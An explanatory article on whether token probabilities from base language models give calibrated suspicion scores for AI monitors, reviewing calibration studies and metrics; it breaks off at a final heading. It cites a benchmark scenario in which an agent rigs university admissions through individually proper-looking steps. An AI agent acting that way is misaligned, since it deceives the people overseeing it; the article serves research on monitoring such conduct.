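# Token probabilities from base language models as calibrated suspicion scores

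## Base models, suspicion scores and calibration

A monitor is a model that reads what an AI system wrote or did and returns a suspicion score, a number for how suspicious it looks. One way to get this score is to show the text to a language model, end the prompt with a question such as "Is this suspicious?", and look up the probability the model assigns to " Yes" as the next word. The model can be a chat assistant or a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Several research groups have found that the probabilities of base models match real frequencies more closely than those of assistants. If this also holds for judgements of suspicion, about 80% of the transcripts that a base model scores at 0.8 would actually be bad.

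### How a language model produces a probability

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token that could come next it computes a real number, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(w)=\frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{u_v}}$$

Here $u_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

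Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these numbers, the log-probabilities. They are about −0.8 for "all" and −1.1 for "the". The difference, 0.3, is also the difference between the two logits, because the sum in the denominator is the same for both words and cancels.

Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, repeats this prediction over enormous amounts of text. At each position, the loss is minus the log of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.44, the loss is about 0.8; if it gave 0.08, the loss is about 2.5. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

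A language model's token probabilities can also be used to classify text. Jurafsky and Martin give a model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probability of "positive" with that of "negative". A monitor can do the same with the label tokens " Yes" (suspicious) and " No" (benign). The log-probability of " Yes" minus that of " No" is the log-odds, which is above zero when " Yes" is likelier. This score measures which word tends to follow a passage like this one, and only labelled cases can show whether it also tracks misconduct.

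### What post-training adds

A base model continues whatever text it is given, including instructions. In a chapter on post-training, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reproduce two failures from early work with GPT. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote a similar request about the theory of gravity. When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote that the small dog crossed the road.

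Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, and it usually has two parts. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers keep the next-token objective but train the model on instructions paired with good responses.

Preference training has a different objective. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate model to those choices and then train the language model towards responses that the separate model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the same kind of comparison without a separate scoring model. Both methods train the language model to produce the preferred response, without penalising it for misjudging how often each word occurs.

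Some papers also use "base model" for any model that serves as the starting point for fine-tuning, including one that is already an assistant. Results on such an assistant count as results on a post-trained model.

### What a monitor does

A monitor may read short chat replies or long records of an agent's actions. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test set for monitors, has 1,000 action records in matched ethical and unethical versions. In one record, an agent handling university admissions publishes the criteria, revises the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses applicants' fit with members of the faculty. Each step looks proper by itself, but together they set up the admission of candidates chosen in advance. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical act and must judge what they will lead to.

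Monitors come in several designs. Guardrail models are classifiers trained on examples of safe and harmful text. Probes are small classifiers that work on the internal activations of a larger model. A third design, the one considered here, is a general language model prompted with the transcript and a question.

One reason to use a base model for suspicion scores is its reported calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found large base models well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found six recent base models better calibrated than their post-trained versions, with an average error of about 0.06 against 0.22. Another reason is that base models have had no preference training, which tends to collapse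 a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward, as Kadavath and colleagues remark of reinforcement learning.

A practical drawback of base models is that they treat instructions as "text to complete rather than commands to execute" (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*), so the prompt has to be a document in which a verdict is the natural next word.

### Two properties of a score

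Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies. If a monitor is calibrated, about 30% of the transcripts it scores 0.3 are bad. Discrimination is how well the scores rank bad transcripts above benign ones, whatever the scores' numerical values.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $N$ cases into $M$ bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of cases that turned out bad, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

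$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{freq}(B_m)-\mathrm{score}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. The value depends on how predictions are binned and which ones are counted. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and count the probability of every answer option. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each of their ten bins and count only the top answer to each question. Their ECE values are therefore not directly comparable.

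For monitoring, the weighting by bin size matters more. If the base rate of bad transcripts is one in ten thousand, a good monitor puts nearly all transcripts in the lowest bins. Its ECE can be tiny even if its few high scores, which people will act on, are badly wrong.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score $s_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a bad case and 0 for a benign one:

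$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a monitor that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the score, so a high score could come from either or both.

Discrimination matters when an operator has to act on the scores, by picking a threshold and flagging every transcript that scores at or above it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases that get flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that do. Both are needed, because a detector can get a respectable-looking F1 score by flagging everything. F1 is a common measure that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bad cases caught. When half the cases are bad, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667, with a TPR and an FPR of 100%. In *PreAct-Bench*, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, a very small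 post-trained model, scores exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas.

The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold is lowered from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under it, called the AUROC or AUC, is a standard measure of discrimination. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* points out that this area equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

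### A worked example

Suppose two monitors score the same 200 transcripts, 90 bad and 110 benign. Both split them into the same high-scoring group of 100, with 80 bad transcripts, and low-scoring group of 100, with 10. Monitor A gives each transcript in the high group 0.8 and each in the low group 0.1. Monitor B gives them 0.99 and 0.6.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the high group (80 of 100 bad) | 0.8 | 0.99 |
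| Score for the low group (10 of 100 bad) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.345 |
| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.268 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| TPR and FPR when only the high group is flagged | 89%, 18% | 89%, 18% |

Monitor A is perfectly calibrated. Monitor B is off by 0.19 in the high group and 0.5 in the low group, an average of 0.345. B's Brier score is worse than that of a monitor that always outputs 0.5, even though B sorts the transcripts far better than chance. The remaining 0.125 in A's score comes from imperfect sorting, because each group still mixes bad and benign cases that A cannot tell apart.

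Monitors A and B rank the transcripts equally well. Of the 9,900 possible pairs of one bad and one benign transcript, the bad one scores higher in 7,200, the benign one scores higher in 200, and 2,500 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives both monitors an AUC of 0.85. An operator who wants to flag only the high group can set a threshold of 0.7 on A or 0.9 on B and will flag the same 100 transcripts. But if the operator picks 0.5 because it seems to mean "more likely than not", A flags only the high group, while B flags all 200 transcripts.

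### Rescaling leaves the ranking alone

The example follows from a general rule. Let $g$ be any strictly increasing function, and replace every score $s$ with $g(s)$. A score $s$ reaches a threshold $t$ exactly when $g(s)$ reaches $g(t)$, so each threshold on the old scale has a counterpart on the new scale that flags the same transcripts. The achievable pairs of TPR and FPR therefore stay the same, and so does the AUROC. Calibration can change greatly, because it depends on the scores' actual values.

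Dividing the log-odds of a two-label score by a positive constant, a form of temperature scaling, is a rescaling of this kind. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of an RLHF model on three evaluations. The same constant would change monitor B's scores of 0.99 and 0.6 to 0.86 and 0.54. The second score is still far from 0.1, because changing the temperature cannot move a score across 0.5. B's log-odds also need to be shifted by a constant, and 200 labelled transcripts are enough to estimate how much.

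Calibration and discrimination don't have to trade off. Under the rule above, B can become as well calibrated as A without losing any of its ability to rank transcripts. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* calls the opposite view, an old claim in medical statistics due to Diamond, a misconception. Neither property guarantees the other, though. A monitor that gave all 200 transcripts a score of 0.45, the overall share of bad ones, would be calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, making it useless for telling bad transcripts from good ones.

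In practice, models with similar discrimination can differ in calibration. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared five models that predict deep vein thrombosis from patient data. Their AUCs all lay between 0.81 and 0.84, but a neural network was well calibrated across the range of risk while a random forest overestimated risk in parts of it. Researchers who look only at the AUC will miss this difference. *External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data* reports that published work assesses calibration far less often than discrimination.

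Post-training changes a model's weights, which can raise one transcript's suspicion score and lower another's, so the ranking may get better or worse. Evidence about calibration can't show which. On the exam questions that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used, the post-trained models were worse calibrated than the base models but chose the right answer more often. If post-training only stretched the scores, the ranking would stay the same. The base model's better calibration would then not improve detection, and a little labelled data would restore the calibration that post-training had removed.

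Most published comparisons suggest that base models are better calibrated than post-trained ones. However, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tested models on sorting user requests by purpose, found mixed results using an approximate measure of confidence. Instruction tuning made calibration worse in five of eight pairs of models and better in three. It is also unclear whether the finding holds for judgements of suspicion, which, unlike exam questions, may have no agreed right answer. Even if it does, better calibration may not help at the very low false-positive rates (FPRs) needed to monitor heavy traffic, since Monitor A is perfectly calibrated but cannot catch anything at an FPR below 18%.

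## Measured calibration before and after post-training

Most of the evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from multiple-choice exams. These have an answer key, so researchers can check whether the options to which a model assigns 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. AI companies ran the first comparisons on their own models in 2022 and 2023, and university groups have since repeated them on open-weight models.

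### The first measurements

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four base models ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Their prompt gave a question, listed the possible answers as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ended with "Answer:". They took the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. The questions came from BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, and from four other sets, including TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. On all five sets, the largest models' probabilities were close to how often those options were correct. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also improved when the prompt included five solved examples.

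The lettered format was important because it lists the possible answers and makes each one a single token. Without a list, a model divides its probability among many wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A monitor that reads the probabilities of " Yes" and " No" has both advantages.

Other formats gave worse results. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and twenty examples in the prompt did not fix this. The ordinary format only requires a model to compare the answers, but to choose "none of the above" correctly it has to judge each answer on its own, as a monitor has to judge a transcript.

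Kadavath and colleagues then tried a true/false format. For each question, they took the right answer and one random wrong answer, and asked the models separately whether each was true. The largest model was well calibrated on BIG Bench except near the ends of the scale, where it was overconfident. This is a problem for a monitor because it flags the transcripts with scores near the top.

The results were weaker again when the model judged its own answers. With no examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability of the "true" label, was poorly calibrated and usually lay near 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. For models of every size, answers from smaller models were also easier to judge. If that carries over to monitoring, a base model will have more trouble judging the output of a stronger system.

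Kadavath and colleagues ran only a brief test on a post-trained model. Later papers most often cite the comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after. These figures describe one model on one exam, and outsiders could not repeat the test because OpenAI did not release the weights.

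### Six pairs of open-weight models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues published a broader comparison in June 2026. They ran MMLU on the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, using two sizes from each open-weight family.

Earlier comparisons of base and post-trained models changed both the weights and the prompt format, because the post-trained models received their questions in a chat template, the markup that separates a user's messages from the assistant's replies. To separate the two effects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested each post-trained model both with the template and with the same plain prompt as the base model. In all three conditions, they read the probabilities of the letters A to D.

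| Model | Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.171 |
| | Post-trained, no template | 68.8% | 0.118 | 0.189 |
| | Post-trained, template | 69.1% | 0.167 | 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.123 |
| | Post-trained, no template | 78.6% | 0.080 | 0.141 |
| | Post-trained, template | 79.3% | 0.109 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | Base | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.171 |
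| | Post-trained, no template | 69.8% | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| | Post-trained, template | 73.0% | 0.242 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | Base | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.114 |
| | Post-trained, no template | 82.1% | 0.113 | 0.128 |
| | Post-trained, template | 83.2% | 0.137 | 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Base | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| | Post-trained, no template | 57.0% | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| | Post-trained, template | 58.1% | 0.421 | 0.416 |
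| Gemma 3 27B | Base | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.142 |
| | Post-trained, no template | 74.4% | 0.223 | 0.226 |
| | Post-trained, template | 74.5% | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Mean of six | Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| | Post-trained, no template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| | Post-trained, template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

In every pair, the ECE rises with post-training and rises again with the template. The mean increases by 0.131 with post-training and by another 0.027 with the template, for a total of 0.158. The increase varies a lot between models, with Llama 3.1 70B's ECE roughly doubling and Gemma 3 4B's growing almost sevenfold. In each family the larger post-trained model is better calibrated than the smaller one.

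Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these figures as covering all four options of each question, but the Brier scores match a calculation that uses only the top answer. For example, the post-trained Gemma 3 4B with the template got 58% of the questions right and has a Brier score of 0.416 in the table. If a question's four probabilities add up to one, the average squared error over the options is at most 0.5 when the top answer is wrong and at most 0.1875 when it is right, so with 42% of answers wrong, the Brier score could not exceed 0.32. A score of 0.416 makes sense if only the top answer counts, because a model that is nearly certain of everything and wrong 42% of the time gets a Brier score of about 0.42.

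This reading also gives each Brier score a reference point. A model with accuracy $a$ that assigns confidence $a$ to every answer is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. For the base Gemma 3 4B, that would be 0.250, and the model scored 0.197. All six base models do better than their reference points. After post-training, only the two Llama models do so with the template. The other four would have had better Brier scores if they had assigned their average accuracy to every answer. Their inflated confidence may be the whole reason, so we can't tell from these figures whether the post-trained models rank their answers worse than the base models do.

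The sample was probably small. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies are multiples of 1/285, to the paper's precision, and 285 is five questions for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With that few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of around 0.05, because each bin holds only a few dozen answers and their accuracy fluctuates by chance. The base models' ECEs of 0.04 to 0.10 are close to this, so the differences among them are weak evidence that some are better calibrated than others. Most of the increases after post-training are too large to be chance. An exception is Llama 3.1 70B without the template, whose ECE rises only from 0.057 to 0.080.

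### Judging one answer at a time

The P(True) test is the closest thing in this study to a monitor's task, because the model judges one answer at a time instead of choosing among four. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the model a question with one proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and read the probability of the "true" label. They did this for all four options of every question. The post-trained results below are for the chat template, with the proposed answer presented as the model's own.

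| Model | Base: ECE | Base: Brier score | Post-trained: ECE | Post-trained: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.193 | 0.233 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.099 | 0.113 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.142 | 0.194 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.188 | 0.655 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.180 | 0.318 | 0.317 |
| Mean | 0.096 | 0.162 | 0.288 | 0.297 |

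The base model is again better calibrated in every pair, but the base models' calibration is less reliable than on the lettered questions. Three have an ECE below 0.05, and the other three have one between 0.13 and 0.19. Good calibration on the lettered questions did not guarantee good calibration on this test. Qwen3 30B had the lowest ECE of all on the lettered questions, but its ECE here was 0.133.

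The table also somewhat overstates the base models' advantage for monitoring. Post-trained models are more confident in answers presented as their own, but a monitor normally reads someone else's text. When the prompt attributed the answer to the user, the post-trained models' mean ECE fell to 0.190, and both Llama models were slightly better calibrated than their base versions. The base models were still better calibrated on average, but their advantage was about half as large.

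The Brier scores are easier to interpret here, because exactly one option in four is correct. A model that knew this and nothing else could answer 0.25 every time. It would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.25-1)^2+\tfrac{3}{4}(0.25-0)^2=0.1875$$

The base Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.1882 and an ECE of 0.021. It is well calibrated but almost uninformative, since it could only get these numbers by giving right and wrong options nearly the same scores. Yet it picked the right letter on 49% of the questions, about twice the rate of guessing, so it has relevant knowledge that its true/false scores barely reflect. The base Gemma 3 27B picked the right letter 73% of the time, but its true/false Brier score is 0.180, barely better than that of the constant answer.

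Llama 3.1 8B is the worst-calibrated base model, but its scores carry more information than those of Gemma 3 4B, the best-calibrated one. Shifting the scores in each bin so that their average equals the observed frequency lowers the Brier score by the mean squared gap between the two, which is at least the square of the ECE. This correction would lower Llama 3.1 8B's Brier score from 0.193 to 0.157 or less. It would improve Gemma 3 4B's score only slightly, leaving it above 0.167, because the mean squared gap cannot exceed the ECE. An operator who chose among the six base models by ECE alone would pick Gemma 3 4B over Llama 3.1 70B, whose Brier score is about half as large.

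After post-training, Gemma 3 4B fails differently. Its ECE is 0.655 and only a quarter of the options are correct, so if its calibration errors are all towards overconfidence, its average score is about 0.9. A monitor that behaved like this would flag almost everything at a threshold of 0.5, as monitor B did in the worked example.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested base models only on MMLU. They also ran tests with mathematics problems, TruthfulQA, an open-ended version of MMLU and the proprietary model GPT-5.2, but in those they used only post-trained models and compared only the two ways of attributing an answer.

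### Results that depend on the measure

Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, looked for and found cases in which post-training leaves calibration intact. They compared seven pairs of base and post-trained models, from OLMo-7B to Qwen2-72B, on five tests of knowledge and common sense. ECE fell after post-training for OLMo-7B and Qwen2-72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and for Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU.

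They also measured static calibration error (SCE), which uses the probabilities of all the answer options, whereas their ECE uses only the probability of the model's preferred answer. In the same three cases, SCE rose or hardly changed. Someone who measured only ECE could therefore have concluded that post-training had improved calibration.

The change in calibration also depended on how confidence was measured. Oh and Hwang used three methods: adding up the scores of all the tokens in an answer, taking the score of the lowest-scoring token, and using the score of the option's letter, as in the studies above. With the lowest-token method, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B became slightly better calibrated on two of the tests, where their SCE fell by between 1% and 6% in relative terms. With the letter method, SCE rose for every model on every test. The models ranked in nearly the same order by size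 of change on each test, with OLMo-7B always changing most and Qwen2-72B least. Oh and Hwang attribute this mainly to differences in post-training data and algorithms.

Oh and Hwang's uniform result with letters is partly due to how they chose their measure. They adopted SCE for their later experiments after seeing that it rose consistently in an earlier one. There is also an independent reason to use SCE, since a measure that ignores rejected options misses much of the information in a model's probabilities. The letter result is the most relevant of their findings because the letter method is the closest to reading a monitor's label token, and it agrees with the findings of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

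*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found the opposite effect, using a different notion of calibration. The paper compared a model's entropy, the average of minus the log-probability the model gives to tokens it generates, with its log loss, the same average over text written by people. The two should match if the model's uncertainty is right.

A base model's entropy on text it generates is higher than its log loss on human text, and the gap grows as the generated text gets longer, because small errors become part of the model's input and lead to more errors. Larger models have almost the same problem on ordinary text. Cao and colleagues estimate from theory that reducing the error tenfold for stories would take about ten billion times as much training data. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, which brought it closer to the log loss in two of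 the three model families they tested, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. In Llama 3 the error seemed to grow, but they suspect that its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, was misconfigured. The tuned models also became worse at predicting human text.

In Llama 2, post-training moved the two kinds of calibration error in opposite directions. The 7-billion-parameter version had one of the largest increases in calibration error in Oh and Hwang's tests with option letters, while Cao and colleagues found that post-training reduced the family's entropy error. These results are compatible because an exam answer is one token that follows a finished prompt, whereas entropy error builds up over hundreds of generated tokens. A base model that reads a transcript and gives a one-token verdict can't build up error this way, but it could if it first wrote several paragraphs of reasoning.

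*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging a model's answers over several paraphrases of a question improves what it calls calibration. But it measures this with AUROC, which captures discrimination, or how well the model's uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. The result therefore doesn't directly show whether a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% probability.

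### Miscalibrated scores can still rank

Among these papers, *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) is the largest study of discrimination, but it included no base models. The study ran 14 post-trained models on five multiple-choice tests, using two phrasings of the prompt and almost 600,000 prompts in all, and recorded the probability of the chosen letter for each answer. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and more accurate models were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with 14 models.

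The same probabilities still helped tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for this task ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, close to chance, to 0.82 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. It rose with accuracy (correlation 0.83), with some exceptions. For example, Mixtral 8x7B answered 69% of the questions correctly, more than Llama 3 8B, but had a lower AUROC (0.62 against 0.71). Plaut and colleagues report the same pattern for 15 models in the 2025 journal version.

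Plaut and colleagues also tested having models decline to answer when their confidence fell below a threshold. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one or two, and declining scored zero. Twenty labelled questions were enough to choose a threshold that substantially improved the models' scores, even though the probabilities were miscalibrated.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information in a model's probabilities without erasing it. The claim that some of the information survives is well supported for the more accurate models. Measuring how much post-training removes would require the AUROC of the corresponding base models on the same tests.

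### From exam questions to suspicion

Exam questions with four options and one right answer help a model to be calibrated because the format reveals the base rate, which is a 25% chance for the average option. The base Gemma 3 4B achieved a low ECE with little more than this. A monitor's prompt, such as a transcript followed by "Is this suspicious?", contains no such clue about the base rate.

A monitor can become badly miscalibrated when the share of bad transcripts changes. Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the transcripts are bad, so a transcript scored 0.9 has nine-to-one odds of being bad. An operator then runs it on traffic where one transcript in 1,000 is bad. If the bad and benign transcripts resemble those in the test set and the monitor scores them the same way, the odds at 0.9 fall by a factor of 999, and fewer than 1% of the transcripts with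 that score are bad. The monitor's ranking of transcripts doesn't change.

Exam questions also have agreed answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues restrict their conclusions to objective question answering and leave open what happens in tasks where correctness is less clear. Two careful reviewers may disagree about whether the same transcript is suspicious. A calibrated score would then have to predict the verdict of a particular reviewer or policy, and the prompt would have to specify which one.

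A base model might also reproduce a verdict that is common in writing but wrong. A commenter on dynomight (2023), *Are language models good at making predictions?*, a blog post about GPT-4's forecasts, made the point that predicting text accurately does not guarantee accurate beliefs about the world. If people habitually rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10%, a good text predictor would round too. Similarly, writers may mostly ask whether something is suspicious when it is. A base model that had learned this would give " Yes" too much probability on ordinary transcripts. The exam results cannot rule this out, because a list of four options does not suggest in the same way which answer is correct.

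Some evidence suggests that calibration fails to carry over between tasks. Kadavath and colleagues added a new output to their 52-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. The predictions were very well calibrated on trivia questions like those in the training data. On LAMBADA, a test of completing passages from stories, they were uniformly too low, with a Brier score of 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Training on more tasks, including LAMBADA itself, lowered the score to 0.108. This evidence is only indirect, because the predictions came from a fine-tuned predictor and not from a base model's label tokens.

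Classification is closer to monitoring than exams are, and the evidence from it is less favourable. Cao and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Liang and colleagues, which found that language models prompted to do a wide range of classification tasks were almost always miscalibrated and overconfident. Cao and colleagues do not separate base from post-trained models in describing this evaluation, so the finding as they report it cannot settle the mixed results on sorting user requests by purpose.

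## Why next-token training calibrates and preference training distorts

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its probabilities to how often each word comes next, while preference training rewards it for giving the answer that people will rate highest. This difference explains much of the gap in calibration on exams between base models and preference-trained models. The pretraining objective also limits how useful a base model's calibration is to a monitor, because the model is calibrated to predict the next word of a document, which may differ from the truth about the conduct the document describes.

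### Log loss and the frequency of the next word

Suppose a base model meets many passages that it cannot tell apart, and that 70% of them continue with " Yes" and 30% with " No". If the model gives " Yes" a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$L(q)=-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is $-0.7/q+0.3/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q=0.7$. The loss there is 0.611. It rises to 0.693 at a probability of 0.5, to 0.765 at 0.9 and to 1.389 at 0.99. At a probability of 1, the average loss is infinite because every " No" has infinite loss. For any other true frequency $p$, the minimum is at $p$. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is another example.

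Scoring a model only on right answers pushes its probabilities toward 0 or 1. Suppose " Yes" is the right label 70% of the time, and the model earns one point for each right label. If it answers " Yes" with probability $q$, its expected score is $0.7q+0.3(1-q)$, or $0.3+0.4q$, which is highest at $q=1$. A model trained to maximize this score should therefore always answer " Yes", although it will be wrong 30% of the time.

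A model rarely sees the same long passage twice, so the 70% has to describe a group of passages. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an argument for why training should still produce some calibration. Take all the responses to which a model gives more than a certain probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale everything so the total is one again. An $s$ slightly below 1 lowers the loss if the model was giving those responses too much probability overall, and an $s$ slightly above 1 lowers it if the model was giving them too little. So once training reaches a point where no such small change helps, their total probability must be about right. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to learn the change. The guarantee is also fairly weak, because it covers one total at one threshold, while ECE compares scores with frequencies at every level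 of confidence.

### From single tokens to whole answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to every level of confidence and to answers of any length. To measure semantic calibration, they ask a model the same question many times, group the answers by meaning regardless of wording, and take the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all go into one group. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where the largest group has 70% of the answers, that group is right 70% of the time.

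Nakkiran and colleagues explain this in three steps, starting with a theorem. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a model's largest group contains 70% of the answers on average but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every answer in that group on those questions would then lower the model's loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss.

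The second step assumes that during pretraining the model has already learned any adjustment that is easy to learn and lowers the loss. Earlier theoretical work partly supports this assumption, but nobody has proved it for language models.

The third step is to identify which adjustments are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, it may have to change the probability of opening with "It's" or "The". This requires an estimate of how likely it is to end up at "Paris" before it has written anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available throughout the answer, a small addition to the network is enough to make the adjustment. They do not prove that training would find that addition.

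Semantic calibration should therefore emerge when a model has been trained with log loss, the questions resemble its training text, and it can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. It doesn't need to predict which answer is correct.

Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, breaks the last of these conditions. On a hard mathematics problem, a model usually cannot predict its final answer until it has done the working, which is also why the working helps. The model has no early estimate to adjust, so the argument gives no reason to expect its confidence to be calibrated.

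### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, and asked the models to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after reasoning. Each prompt contained five solved examples, and they sampled 50 answers to each question.

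Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Calibration did not improve with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so the benefit of size may depend on the question format.

The base models became underconfident on the mathematics problems when they reasoned before answering. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often made up well under 100% of the sampled answers. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the difficulty of mathematics cannot explain the result. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-on modules to predict, from the question alone, how a model's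 answers would be distributed. Models whose answer distributions were easier to predict tended to be better calibrated.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. One comparison tested the base version of Mistral-7B, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and a version that also had DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning keeps the log loss and DPO replaces it.

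Other evidence is mixed. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) measured calibration on trivia questions for models trained to reason at length. A model trained with reinforcement learning alone had an ECE of 0.156, 0.042 higher than its starting model. Supervised fine-tuning alone also made calibration worse. But GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both kinds of training, had an ECE of 0.120, slightly better than its base model's 0.146. These models differ in much besides the type of training, so the comparison is weak evidence about causes. It does show that supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration and that reinforcement learning does not always do so.

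Nakkiran and colleagues suggest why fine-tuning on log loss could fail to produce a calibrated model. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often continue past that point because accuracy is still improving, and some of their classifiers end up severely overconfident. Anyone who fine-tunes a monitor for accuracy could make the same mistake.

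A base model that gives its verdict in one token easily meets two of the three conditions. It has trained only on log loss, and the probability it would have to predict in advance is the probability of the next token. It may not meet the third condition, resemblance to training text, because few documents consist of a long record of an AI agent's actions followed by a verdict. Training lowers the average loss over all text, and a large error on such rare documents barely affects that average. A base model may still carry over what it has learned from moderation logs or incident reports, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

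### Calibrated to text or to conduct

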